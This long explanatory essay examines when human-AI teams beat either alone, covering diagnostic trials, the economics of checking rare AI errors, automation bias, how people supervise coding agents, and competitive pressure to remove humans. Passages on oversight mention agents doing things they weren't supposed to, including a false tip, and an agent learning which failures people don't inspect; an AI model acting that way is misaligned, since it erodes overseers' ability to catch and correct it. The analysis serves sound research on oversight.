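A person and an AI make better decisions together than either does alone only when the AI's ability falls within a certain range. An AI below that range makes the person's decisions worse, and an AI above it does better without the person. The range narrows as the overlap between them grows, but when overlap is low, a person can still improve the decisions of an AI that knows considerably more than they do.

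In this model, an AI that keeps improving eventually does better alone than with a person, but only because the person keeps double-counting evidence they share. Someone who weighed the evidence perfectly would always improve the team as long as she knew something the AI didn't, as a doctor who has examined the patient often does. Training people to recognise shared evidence would therefore let them improve teams with stronger AIs, and so would software that separates what is new in the AI's advice from what they already know.

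These theories describe how to combine answers or evidence that the partners already have. They leave out discussion that produces a new answer, for instance when a doctor mentions a patient's recent holiday and the AI suggests an infection neither had considered. The 2024 meta-analysis also excludes tasks that the person or the AI can't do alone.

The theories don't cover revising a draft either. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, healthcare professionals rated explanations of end-of-life care. An estimated 85% of ratings were high for AI drafts that physicians had revised, compared with 65% for physicians' own texts and 53% for unrevised AI drafts. But the AI wasn't the stronger writer in this study, so the result is consistent with the meta-analysis.

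### Pooling separate diagnoses

The strongest result in favour of hybrid teams comes from *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, a 2025 study led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. Zöller, Berger and colleagues collected 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had given for 2,133 written cases on an online platform, then had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, diagnose the same cases. Four of the five models did better than the average physician. Adding one physician's answer still improved every model's results, and adding more physicians improved them further.

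Each physician or model listed up to five diagnoses in order of likelihood. No physician saw an AI's answer, and nobody overruled anyone else. A program added up the votes, counting a first choice as one vote, a second choice as half a vote, a third choice as a third of a vote, and so on. It multiplied each vote by a weight based on accuracy in a separate set of cases, with a separate weight for each model and a single weight for all physicians.

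For example, suppose the AI has a weight of 1 and physicians have a weight of 0.7. The AI lists pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, so pneumonia gets 1 point and the clot gets 0.5. A physician whose first choice is the clot raises the clot's score to 1.2, and it wins. If her only choice is heart failure, which the AI didn't list, heart failure gets 0.7 points and pneumonia still wins. A second physician who independently suggests heart failure would raise its score to 1.4, and it would win.

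This rule weights a physician's vote by physicians' past accuracy, regardless of how confident she is. She can change the AI's first choice only if her diagnosis is among the AI's other choices or another physician agrees with her. People who can overrule the AI need no such support, which is why they replace so many of its right answers with wrong ones.

Pooling worked because physicians and models made different mistakes. When a model failed to list the right diagnosis, an individual physician listed it 30–38% of the time, and a group of five did so 55–65% of the time. There are thousands of possible diagnoses, so right answers tend to coincide more often than wrong ones. The models agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when they were wrong, so a second model was a less independent check than a physician.

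These groups were simulated, and the cases were written descriptions. The platform's editors may have favored interesting cases and left out many routine ones. Zöller and colleagues therefore think the improvement is probably the most a clinic could expect.

The models are also old now, and the gain was smallest for the best of them. That model left the right diagnosis off its list in about 34% of cases. If a physician supplies the right diagnosis in 30% of those, she can add at most about 10 percentage points. If a newer model misses only 8% and she supplies the same share, the limit falls to 2.4 points. The actual gain would be smaller, because her correct suggestion might not win the vote and the cases a better model still misses may be harder for her too.

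Dividing up the cases is another way to avoid overruling. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports on a study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard. An AI outperformed 78% of them on one measure of accuracy, but its advice did not improve their performance on average because they gave it too little weight. Rajpurkar proposes that the AI read the scans it is confident about and that clinicians read the rest, with help from the AI only when they are unsure.

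Suppose an AI is right in 776 of the 800 cases where it is confident, but in only 124 of the other 200. It scores 90% overall. If a doctor decides only those 200 cases and gets 140 right, the pair scores 91.6%, even if she would do worse than the AI across all 1,000, because she can't overturn the AI's 776 right answers. This works only if the AI can tell which cases it is likely to get wrong and the doctor is better than the AI at those cases.

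### Trials with doctors and language models

In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that doctors will soon make some AI care worse. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, predicts that autonomous AI will be ready for some medical work by 2030. They relied on the 2024 meta-analysis and on a review of 52 clinical studies in which teams did no better than AI alone, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). They acknowledged that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. One co-author runs an AI health company, and another holds investments in that company and in OpenAI.

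John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, replied that physicians "have to be in the loop", according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). He doubted that people with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. He may be right about what patients want even if the AI would diagnose them better.

Randomised trials have had mixed results. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes an early trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians who could use GPT-4, 74% for those who couldn't, and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

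In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tried to design a better way for clinicians and AI to work together. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case separately from the clinician, then list where the two agreed and disagreed and criticise both sets of diagnoses. The clinician could discuss the result with GPT-4 before answering. Seventy clinicians took part.

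| Who diagnosed the cases | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Clinicians who gave their opinion before seeing the AI's | 82% |
| Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The differences between the AI and the teams were small enough to be due to chance. The new design seems to have removed most of the loss that physicians caused in the earlier trial, but the teams still didn't beat the AI. When clinicians gave their opinion first, seeing the AI's analysis improved their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lowered them in 8%.

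The AI's second opinion wasn't very independent either. In a sample of cases that Everett and colleagues checked, the AI's own analysis included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had seen them, but only 3% of the time when it went first. By repeating the clinician's diagnoses, the AI increased the overlap between their answers, which makes a team less useful.

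*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also found no significant difference between AI-assisted physicians and the AI alone, but its estimate was very imprecise. The physicians' odds of being right could have been anywhere from less than half to more than three times the AI's.

Real clinics may differ from both simulations. In Kenya, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* followed 9,691 patients in 16 clinics. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI assistance and 2.0% of those whose clinicians didn't, which is not a significant difference. The trial didn't test the AI deciding alone, so it can't show whether the clinicians worsened the AI's results or protected patients from its mistakes.

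Studies that compare people with a stronger AI often don't test the two working together. In one that Emanuel and his co-authors cite, OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases. With a gap that large, a physician who often overruled o3 would probably make the diagnoses less accurate. But the benefit of pooling their diagnoses depends on whether the physicians were right in cases that o3 got wrong, and the comparison doesn't show this.

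### An experiment with today's strongest models

To settle the question for medical diagnosis, researchers would need to test the strongest available models on new cases and compare several kinds of team. This would take more groups than the randomised tests Michelle Vaccaro recommends to organisations in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, which compare people alone, AI alone and both together. She recommends these tests because organisations tend to overestimate how well their current systems work.

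| Group | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| AI alone, with extra computing that costs as much as a doctor's time | Whether the money is better spent on the AI |
| Two different AIs with pooled answers | Whether a second AI can replace the doctor |
| Doctor who may overrule the AI | The usual arrangement |
| Doctor and AI with separate answers, pooled by fixed weights | Whether the doctor's errors are still different enough to help |
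| AI that passes its uncertain cases to a doctor | Whether the AI knows when it needs help |
| Doctor and AI who discuss the case before answering | Whether discussion produces better answers than either began with |

The doctors should have worked with the same AI for several weeks and learned how each case turned out. They should also earn more for accurate answers, since otherwise a poor result might only show that they had stopped paying attention. They would need to see real patients, because written cases leave out what a doctor learns from an examination. The AI could make its diagnoses in the background while the doctors treated those patients as usual, and researchers could later compare every answer with the confirmed diagnosis.

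The experiment would have to be large. Suppose the AI is right in 95% of cases, and a doctor corrects its errors in 3% of all cases but replaces its right answers with wrong ones in 2%. The team then scores 96%. Researchers would need about 3,900 cases for an 80% chance of detecting that one-point improvement, and more if each doctor handled many of them. Everett and colleagues' main analysis had 254 cases, so it could easily have missed an effect of this size.

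If none of the groups with doctors beat the two pooled AIs at the same cost, Gwern would be right about this kind of diagnosis. If doctors improved the result only when a fixed rule combined the answers, hospitals would have a reason to keep asking for doctors' opinions but not to let doctors overrule the AI. Researchers would then have to repeat the experiment with each new generation of models, because a doctor who improves the result by one point this year may not improve it at all next year.

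## Can people oversee work they could not do themselves?

A hospital might have a doctor oversee an AI that outperforms her, even if her overrides don't raise its average accuracy, so that she can catch a rare disaster. An overseer may have to notice that something is wrong, judge whether a particular result is right, or stop the system before it does harm. Someone who can do one of these can't necessarily do the others.

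Suppose an AI agent pays a company's bills. An accountant who reads an invoice closely can judge whether the company owes the money, but this doesn't help if she never opens the one invoice in 1,000 that is fraudulent. A clerk with no training in accounting might notice that a supplier's bank details changed overnight. Neither can prevent the loss if the bank has already sent the money.

People can detect some failures only by looking at many cases together. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI in diagnosis, describes a model for predicting sepsis that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't see the pattern. A statistician with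 a hospital's records could have found the pattern without knowing how to treat sepsis.

### The cost of looking for rare errors

Noticing errors gets harder as they become rarer, partly because looking for them pays off less often. Suppose an overseer checks documents that an AI has written. Checking one costs her c in time and effort, the AI makes an error in a share p of them, and she earns a reward R for each error she catches. If she always finds the error when she checks, checking is worth her while only if

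pR ≥ c, or equivalently R ≥ c / p

Suppose a check takes a reviewer five minutes of effort, which she values at $2. For checking to be worth her effort, the reward for catching an error has to be at least $40 when the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and at least $2,000 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time.

The average reward per document is $2 in both cases, because she earns the larger reward less often. Better AI therefore needn't make checking more expensive if the firm can see which errors she catches. But with the more reliable AI, she has a 37% chance of checking 1,000 documents, about two weeks' work, without finding an error. Few people would accept pay that uncertain, and many would stop concentrating.

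The firm may also learn only whether the final document was right, not whether she corrected an error. It then has to pay her for every correct document. Checking still raises her chance of being paid by only p, so the payment must still be at least c / p, but the firm now pays it for nearly every document. With the more reliable AI, it would pay about $2,000 per document for $2 worth of checking.

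### Bastani and Cachon's contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, call this problem the "human-AI contracting paradox". In their 2025 model, a worker can save effort by passing on the AI's answer unchecked. To prevent this, an employer who rewards accuracy has to raise the payment in inverse proportion to the AI's error rate. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, a firm might respond by limiting or delaying its use of advanced AI, relying on AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people alert.

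Choosing a worse AI can be the cheapest option. Suppose each uncaught error costs the firm in the example $100,000.

| | AI wrong 5% of the time | AI wrong 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per document if nobody checks | $5,000 | $100 |
| Payment per document needed for checking | $40 | $2,000 |
| Cheapest choice | Pay for checking: $40 | Don't check: $100 |

The firm does better with the worse AI and an attentive person than with the better AI alone. It would do better still if it could get the same person to check the better AI's work for $2 a document.

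The paradox arises only if the employer can't charge her for mistakes. A fine of $2,000 for each error she let through would give her the same incentive, and the firm would need to pay her only about $2 per document, but few employees could afford to take such a job. The calculation also assumes that she cares only about pay and effort, while a doctor who would be horrified to miss a cancer has another reason to look. Knowledge at Wharton warns that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails.

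Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case of a more general one. They prove that if pay depends only on accuracy, the payment needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate, p, approaches zero. Under simple payment rules, it grows at least in proportion to 1/p. For more elaborate rules, they prove only that it grows at least as fast as log(1/p) when the worker is indifferent to risk. As the error rate falls from 5% to 0.1%, 1/p rises 50-fold but log(1/p) only 2.3-fold, so a more elaborate rule might make the problem much less severe.

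Their own solution is to plant errors and pay a bonus for catching them. If the firm puts a known error in 2% of the documents, a $100 bonus makes checking worthwhile, because the expected bonus per document is 0.02 × $100 = $2. The bonus doesn't have to rise as the AI improves. The firm can create the errors by altering some of the AI's answers or reusing the AI's past mistakes, as long as the overseer can't recognise a planted error without doing the check.

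Planting errors works best for tasks that someone can already do, because the firm has to know the right answer. If nobody at the firm understands the work, a convincing mistake is hard to invent, and an old model's mistakes may not resemble a new one's. Yin and colleagues tested their method on real survey and protein data but assumed how workers would respond to the bonus, so the tests don't show whether people would check more.

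Some experiments support the idea that people can put in less effort when the AI is better. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés. According to Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and made worse judgements than those with the weaker one. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* also found, in an online fact-checking experiment, that people put in less effort when the AI was confident. Yet they still gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement.

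Someone may even accept the AI's answer when she knows her own would be better. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) shows that this is rational if

AI's accuracy ≥ her accuracy − (cost of her effort / what she has at stake)

If thinking a case through costs a reviewer $1 and she has $10 at stake, she should accept the answer of an AI that is right 80% of the time, even if she would be right 89% of the time. Her employer may have much more at stake and would then want her to think the case through.

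### Automation bias in mammography

A suggestion can mislead even people who make the effort to look carefully. Sánchez thinks the clearest estimate of automation bias comes from the mammogram experiment that Margondai and colleagues describe. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The radiologists assigned each image a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

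| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the experts got most of the misleading cases wrong. The figures don't show how well they would have read those cases without a suggestion. Sánchez also points out that the AI was simulated, its error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. The experiment shows that bad advice can mislead radiologists, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in a clinic.

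Later results are mixed. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared how nine readers interpreted brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 63% normal without AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% normal either way. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy about equally in both cases, so part of what researchers call automation bias may be a general tendency to trust advice.

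People can also overlook what an AI fails to flag. In a small study with an unusually large number of AI errors, ten breast-screening readers found a median of 71% of one set of cancers on their own, compared with 39% when they used an AI that had missed them. But in a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, versus 5.0 with the standard method, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI support. Automation bias may still have caused some mistakes in the trial, but it didn't cancel out the benefit.

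### How people supervise coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides evidence from everyday work with Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, users had to approve each action by default, but they could switch on full auto-approve, which let the agent act without asking. The study measured how often people used that setting, but not how often they approved a request without reading it.

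| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approve | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The auto-approve figures compare people who had fewer than 50 sessions with people who had 750.

Anthropic sees this shift from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed as a sign that experienced users haven't given up oversight. That is plausible, but they may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. They are also unusually heavy users. The auto-approve figures cover people who signed up after mid-September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day.

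Users often interrupt the agent for reasons that have little to do with catching mistakes. They supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, while in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If those shares also hold for experienced users, such users interrupt to supply context or corrections in only about 3% of turns. That rate could be enough if the agent seldom needs correcting, but the study can't show how many errors users missed.

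Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's staff doubled, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Interventions could have fallen because the agent needed less help or because people had stopped checking its work. The rise in the success rate makes the first explanation more likely, but an employer couldn't tell which was true in work where nobody can measure success.

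People also supervised complex work less closely. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because the AI that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Claude Code partly compensates for the looser supervision by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions help when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but not when it is confidently wrong.

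### Stopping an agent in time

An overseer who notices a mistake and understands it may still be too late. The longest 0.1% of Claude Code's turns lasted more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes three months earlier. An agent that acts every five seconds can take 540 actions before a user who checks every 45 minutes sees the first one. Companies may take much longer to discover a problem. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed recent cases in which their agents did things they weren't supposed to, one of which took two months to detect and report, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

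Stopping in time matters most for actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions in its customer data were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, about eight of every 1,000 actions an agent takes would be irreversible. A person could review those eight with some care before approving them, and correct mistakes in the rest later.

This arrangement relies on someone, or some software, recognising the eight. Deleting a file, for example, is reversible only if there is a backup, and an agent may not have that information. Many small reversible changes can also add up to one that is very hard to undo. Where a person is too slow, the company can set limits in advance. The agent that pays bills could have a daily spending cap, and the bank could hold large payments for 24 hours. The accountant would then have time to act without watching constantly.

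### Does supervising AI wear down the supervisor?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of today's agents makes people worse at overseeing them over time, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand a task to an agent get less practice at it and lose track of the details, so they become less able to spot mistakes or take over, even though the cases left to them are the rare and difficult ones. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem among industrial operators as an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues think AI agents make it worse by producing long plans and records faster than anyone can read them.

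Mitchell and colleagues also raise the possibility that her lapses could affect the agent. Suppose a developer treats each approval as a sign of good work and trains the next version on it. If a tired user approves a confident summary without reading the details, the training rewards confident summaries, and the next version's work becomes easier to approve but harder to check. An agent might even learn which failures people tend not to inspect. This loop depends on developers using approvals as a reward without checking the work in some other way.

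The evidence for loss of skill is still limited. Sánchez found only one study that measured it directly in doctors. The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI, but in only 22.4% in the three months after. There was no comparison group, so a change in patients or the time of year could explain some of the fall. The study also didn't measure how well doctors caught the AI's mistakes.

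Loss of skill could still matter a great deal for beginners, who may never acquire the knowledge that today's experts use to judge an AI's work. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) shows in a mathematical model that more AI assistance can reduce productivity after accounting for its effect on how people develop skills.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way, and that agents are improving too fast for people to adapt. Anthropic's figures on interruptions suggest that some users are adapting, but those users mostly work in software, where mistakes are unusually easy to find.

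### Remedies

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies. The examples show how each might apply to a programmer who supervises a coding agent.

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | She writes down how she would fix a bug before she sees the agent's plan |
| Decision design | The agent completes a whole feature and shows her all the changes together |
| Behavioural monitoring | Her employer plants errors and checks whether her reviews are getting shorter |
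| Training and exercises | She regularly writes code without the agent |
| Workload and scheduling | She takes compulsory breaks and shares long reviews with colleagues |
| Role design | Someone who gains nothing from releasing the code approves it |

Breaks and planted errors work even when she doesn't realise her attention is slipping. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI. Most of the remedies also take up time the agent was supposed to save.

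It isn't clear how well people oversee AI when they give their own opinion first or are trained in using it. In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians who gave their opinion before seeing the AI's scored slightly lower than those who saw the AI's first. Sánchez describes another trial, in which 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The training wasn't enough to stop the AI's wrong suggestions from making their reasoning less accurate. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the training helped.

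### When checking is easier than doing

These difficulties are much smaller when checking a result takes less skill than producing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 could take someone a long time with pencil and paper. If an AI answers 83 and 97, anyone who can multiply can check the answer in a minute. They don't need to know how the AI found the numbers, and their ability to check doesn't decline as the AI gets better at finding them.

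Sánchez suggests that AI may have helped doctors more with scans than with open-ended diagnosis because its findings on scans are easier to check. A radiologist can look at a spot that software marks as suspicious, but checking a diagnosis proposed by a language model takes much the same reasoning as making it. This explanation fits the trials, but none of them tested it.

Mathematics now has the most powerful check. A mathematician or an AI can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program then verifies that every step follows from the rules. Fatigue and fluent writing don't affect the result, so the incentive problem disappears for that part of the work. The program can also verify a proof that no person has understood.

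On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had written, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. If each manuscript took two days to check, one specialist would need about six working years to check them all. About 45% came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). That left about 400 manuscripts that needed some other check. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026).

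Even after a proof checker accepts a proof, people have to make sure that the formal statement means what the paper says it means. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both are natural numbers, so a careless statement about differences could be true for an uninteresting reason. Reading the statement and its definitions takes mathematical knowledge, but usually far less than finding the proof. Checking a proof also doesn't show whether the research was conducted properly. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reports that experts accused OpenAI of research misconduct after an earlier release in August, although the company took responsibility for the correctness of its results.

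Most work has a weaker check or none at all.

| Work | Available check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Proof-checking program | Whether the statement is the intended one |
| Software | Running it and testing it | Situations that the tests leave out |
| Marked spot on a scan | Looking at the spot | Cancers that the AI didn't mark |
| Diagnosis from a patient's history | Working through the case again, or waiting for the outcome | Errors that the second doctor would also make |
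| Ten-year company strategy | Waiting ten years | Whether another strategy would have done better |

Anthropic names law, medicine and finance as fields where checking an agent's output may take considerable effort. Some of this work is still easy to check. For instance, a clerk can confirm that every case cited in a legal brief exists, but she can't tell as easily whether the brief left out the argument that would have won.

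A firm could use a second AI to look for flaws in the first one's brief or strategy. This would help a person who can recognise a serious flaw once it is pointed out. But if the two systems disagreed about something she didn't understand, she would still have to decide which to believe. If both missed the same flaw, she might never learn of it.

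## Does competition push people out of the team?

Overseeing an AI takes time, and an organisation with rivals may decide that it can't accept the delay. Gwern argued that where rivals gain by acting faster or more cheaply, this delay makes organisations that keep a person in each decision lose ground until they remove the person or drop out. The argument applies even to people who improve the AI's decisions. AI companies and armed forces are good places to test it, because both face strong rivals and can get the most capable systems.

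### What the claim requires

Suppose a firm earns g from each decision and pays a person w to check it. Without her, the AI makes k decisions in the time the team takes to make one, but each costs the firm an average of d in errors that she would have caught. Removing her pays if

k(g − d) > g − w

If a decision earns $10 and checking it costs $2, the team nets $8 per decision. The table shows how much the AI's errors must cost before the firm makes more money by keeping the human checker.

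| Decisions the AI makes alone for each one the team makes | Removing her pays if errors cost less than |
|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 per decision |
| 3 | $7.33 |
| 10 | $9.20 |

If she causes no delay, she only has to prevent $2 of damage per decision to be worth her pay. But if the firm could do ten times as much business without her, she has to prevent almost as much damage per decision as the decision earns.

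The pressure is therefore strong only when four conditions hold. The AI must be able to make the whole decision fairly well by itself, since otherwise d is too large. Extra decisions must bring extra income, which they do for a trading firm but not for a company that considers one merger a year. Her check must also delay the work. If she can review results afterwards, or if several people can check cases in parallel, k stays close to 1. Finally, the firm must be free to remove her, without a law, an agreement between rivals or anything else requiring it to keep her.

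A firm also counts only the share of error costs that it pays. Suppose k is 3 and errors cost $9 per decision, but outsiders bear half of that. The firm earns 3 × ($10 − $4.50) = $16.50 without her and $8 with her, so it removes her. Including the outsiders' losses, the total gain without her is only 3 × ($10 − $9) = $3, and everyone together would have been better off if she had stayed.

### AI research at Google DeepMind

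AI companies compete intensely, and their own researchers are among the first to use each new model. If competition quickly pushes people out of teams anywhere, it should do so at these companies.

At Google DeepMind, AI wrote most of the production code by October 2026, but people were still involved in about 88% of code changes. The lab's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research, and found that AI was automating some parts of the research while people remained involved. According to Decrypt's article on the report, the lab's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and the lab credited the new model's above-trend score to more computing and organisational investment.

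In the 88% figure, an engineer who rewrites half of a change counts the same as one who types a single correction. The other 12% of changes might be routine updates, or they might include important design choices. But the figure does show that people hadn't yet become rare in the process, despite the competition.

Seven weeks later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression when he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI now helps researchers design models, generate training data and find faults. Kavukcuoglu also said that people would keep oversight of the process.

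Kavukcuoglu's statement and the October report may both be right. AI may have begun to contribute more in the meantime, or it may have been contributing all along, if progress was getting harder and the lab needed AI's help just to keep up its steady rate. An interview can't settle this, because Kavukcuoglu gave his opinion of the causes, not a measurement.

Competition can also reduce what people do without removing them from the team. Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, an average of 12 days apart. If the same staff had 12 days to examine each model instead of two months, they would still be involved but could examine much less. But Google may well have tested the four models in parallel, so the release dates don't show how long the testers had.

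### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had staff inside Anthropic for the eleven weeks ending on October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

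The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index of combined benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

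METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic would be working at twice its old pace with AI's help and 1.2 times its old pace without it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation.

This is evidence of a very productive hybrid team. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic therefore seems to have doubled its pace while people still did essential work. The competitive argument applies only where AI can make the whole decision alone. That isn't yet true of the most important parts of the job, so the argument doesn't yet predict that people will leave them.

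That could change quickly. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Informed observers have underestimated the pace before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a smaller experiment on how much a better AI helps the person who works with it. Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a model-training script, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

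An employer could use that gain to get nearly twice as much from each researcher, or to employ fewer of them. Predicting which would also require knowing how far Fable 5 gets on the same task without a person. If it gets just as far, a rival could avoid the 4.4 hours by leaving the person out.

### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

Researchers often call the ability to pick worthwhile experiments "taste". It is a natural candidate for the human share of the work, since AI already writes most of the code. Jaffe and Sherburn tested taste in *TasteVal*. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew conclusions from the results. The same coding agent ran every experiment, so the test measured the choice of experiments and not programming skill.

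Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing as the best expert on each task. If the best expert needed 230 hours of computing to reach a result, Opus 5.5 would need about 100. A typical expert would need more than the best one. AI's efficiency on these tasks had been doubling about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, AI would have matched the best experts only about three and a half months before Opus 5.5.

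*TasteVal* is strong evidence that AI can choose experiments well alone, but the 2.3-fold figure compares the model with the experts and doesn't measure what an expert and Opus 5.5 would achieve together. An expert might improve the result by spotting a dead end that the model misses, or worsen it by overruling the model's better ideas, as clinicians overruled the stronger AI in the diagnostic studies.

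*TasteVal* and DeepMind's report seem to conflict because they measure different things. A large lead in one step of research can have a small effect on how much work gets done overall. Suppose a lab spends 30% of its computing on experiments like those in *TasteVal*. Choosing them 2.3 times as efficiently would free about 17% of the lab's computing, enough to do about 1.2 times as much work overall. The lab would gain less if its researchers were waiting for something else, such as a long training run.

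DeepMind's 88% and METR's doubling don't contradict each other either. The first describes how often people take part and the second how fast the work goes, and a lab can speed up a great deal while people stay involved in most changes. The companies may also differ from one another. The disagreement is over whether AI has accelerated research from end to end. METR's benchmark results are weak evidence on that question because benchmarks use well-specified tasks, which AI improves at most easily.

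### Human-machine teams in war

Armed forces use the term "human-machine teaming" for combining people's judgement with machines' speed, numbers and endurance. The British Ministry of Defence's 2018 concept note *Human-Machine Teaming* treated combining the two effectively as a source of military advantage in itself. The US Air Force's planned Collaborative Combat Aircraft, for example, are uncrewed jets that would fly alongside crewed fighters, whose pilots would give them tasks without having to steer them.

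These teams come under pressure when attacks arrive faster than people can respond. Suppose 20 drones approach a base at even intervals over one minute. An operator who needs ten seconds to examine each one and approve a shot can deal with only six. Four operators working in parallel could deal with all 20, or a commander could authorise the system in advance to shoot at anything that approaches from a certain direction. Speed alone therefore removes people from approving individual shots before it removes them from deciding whether to fight.

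Adding operators doesn't help if the enemy jams the radio link. A drone that has lost contact can turn back, continue towards a target that a person has already chosen, or choose a target itself. If an army allows only the first of these, its enemy can make the drones turn back just by jamming the link.

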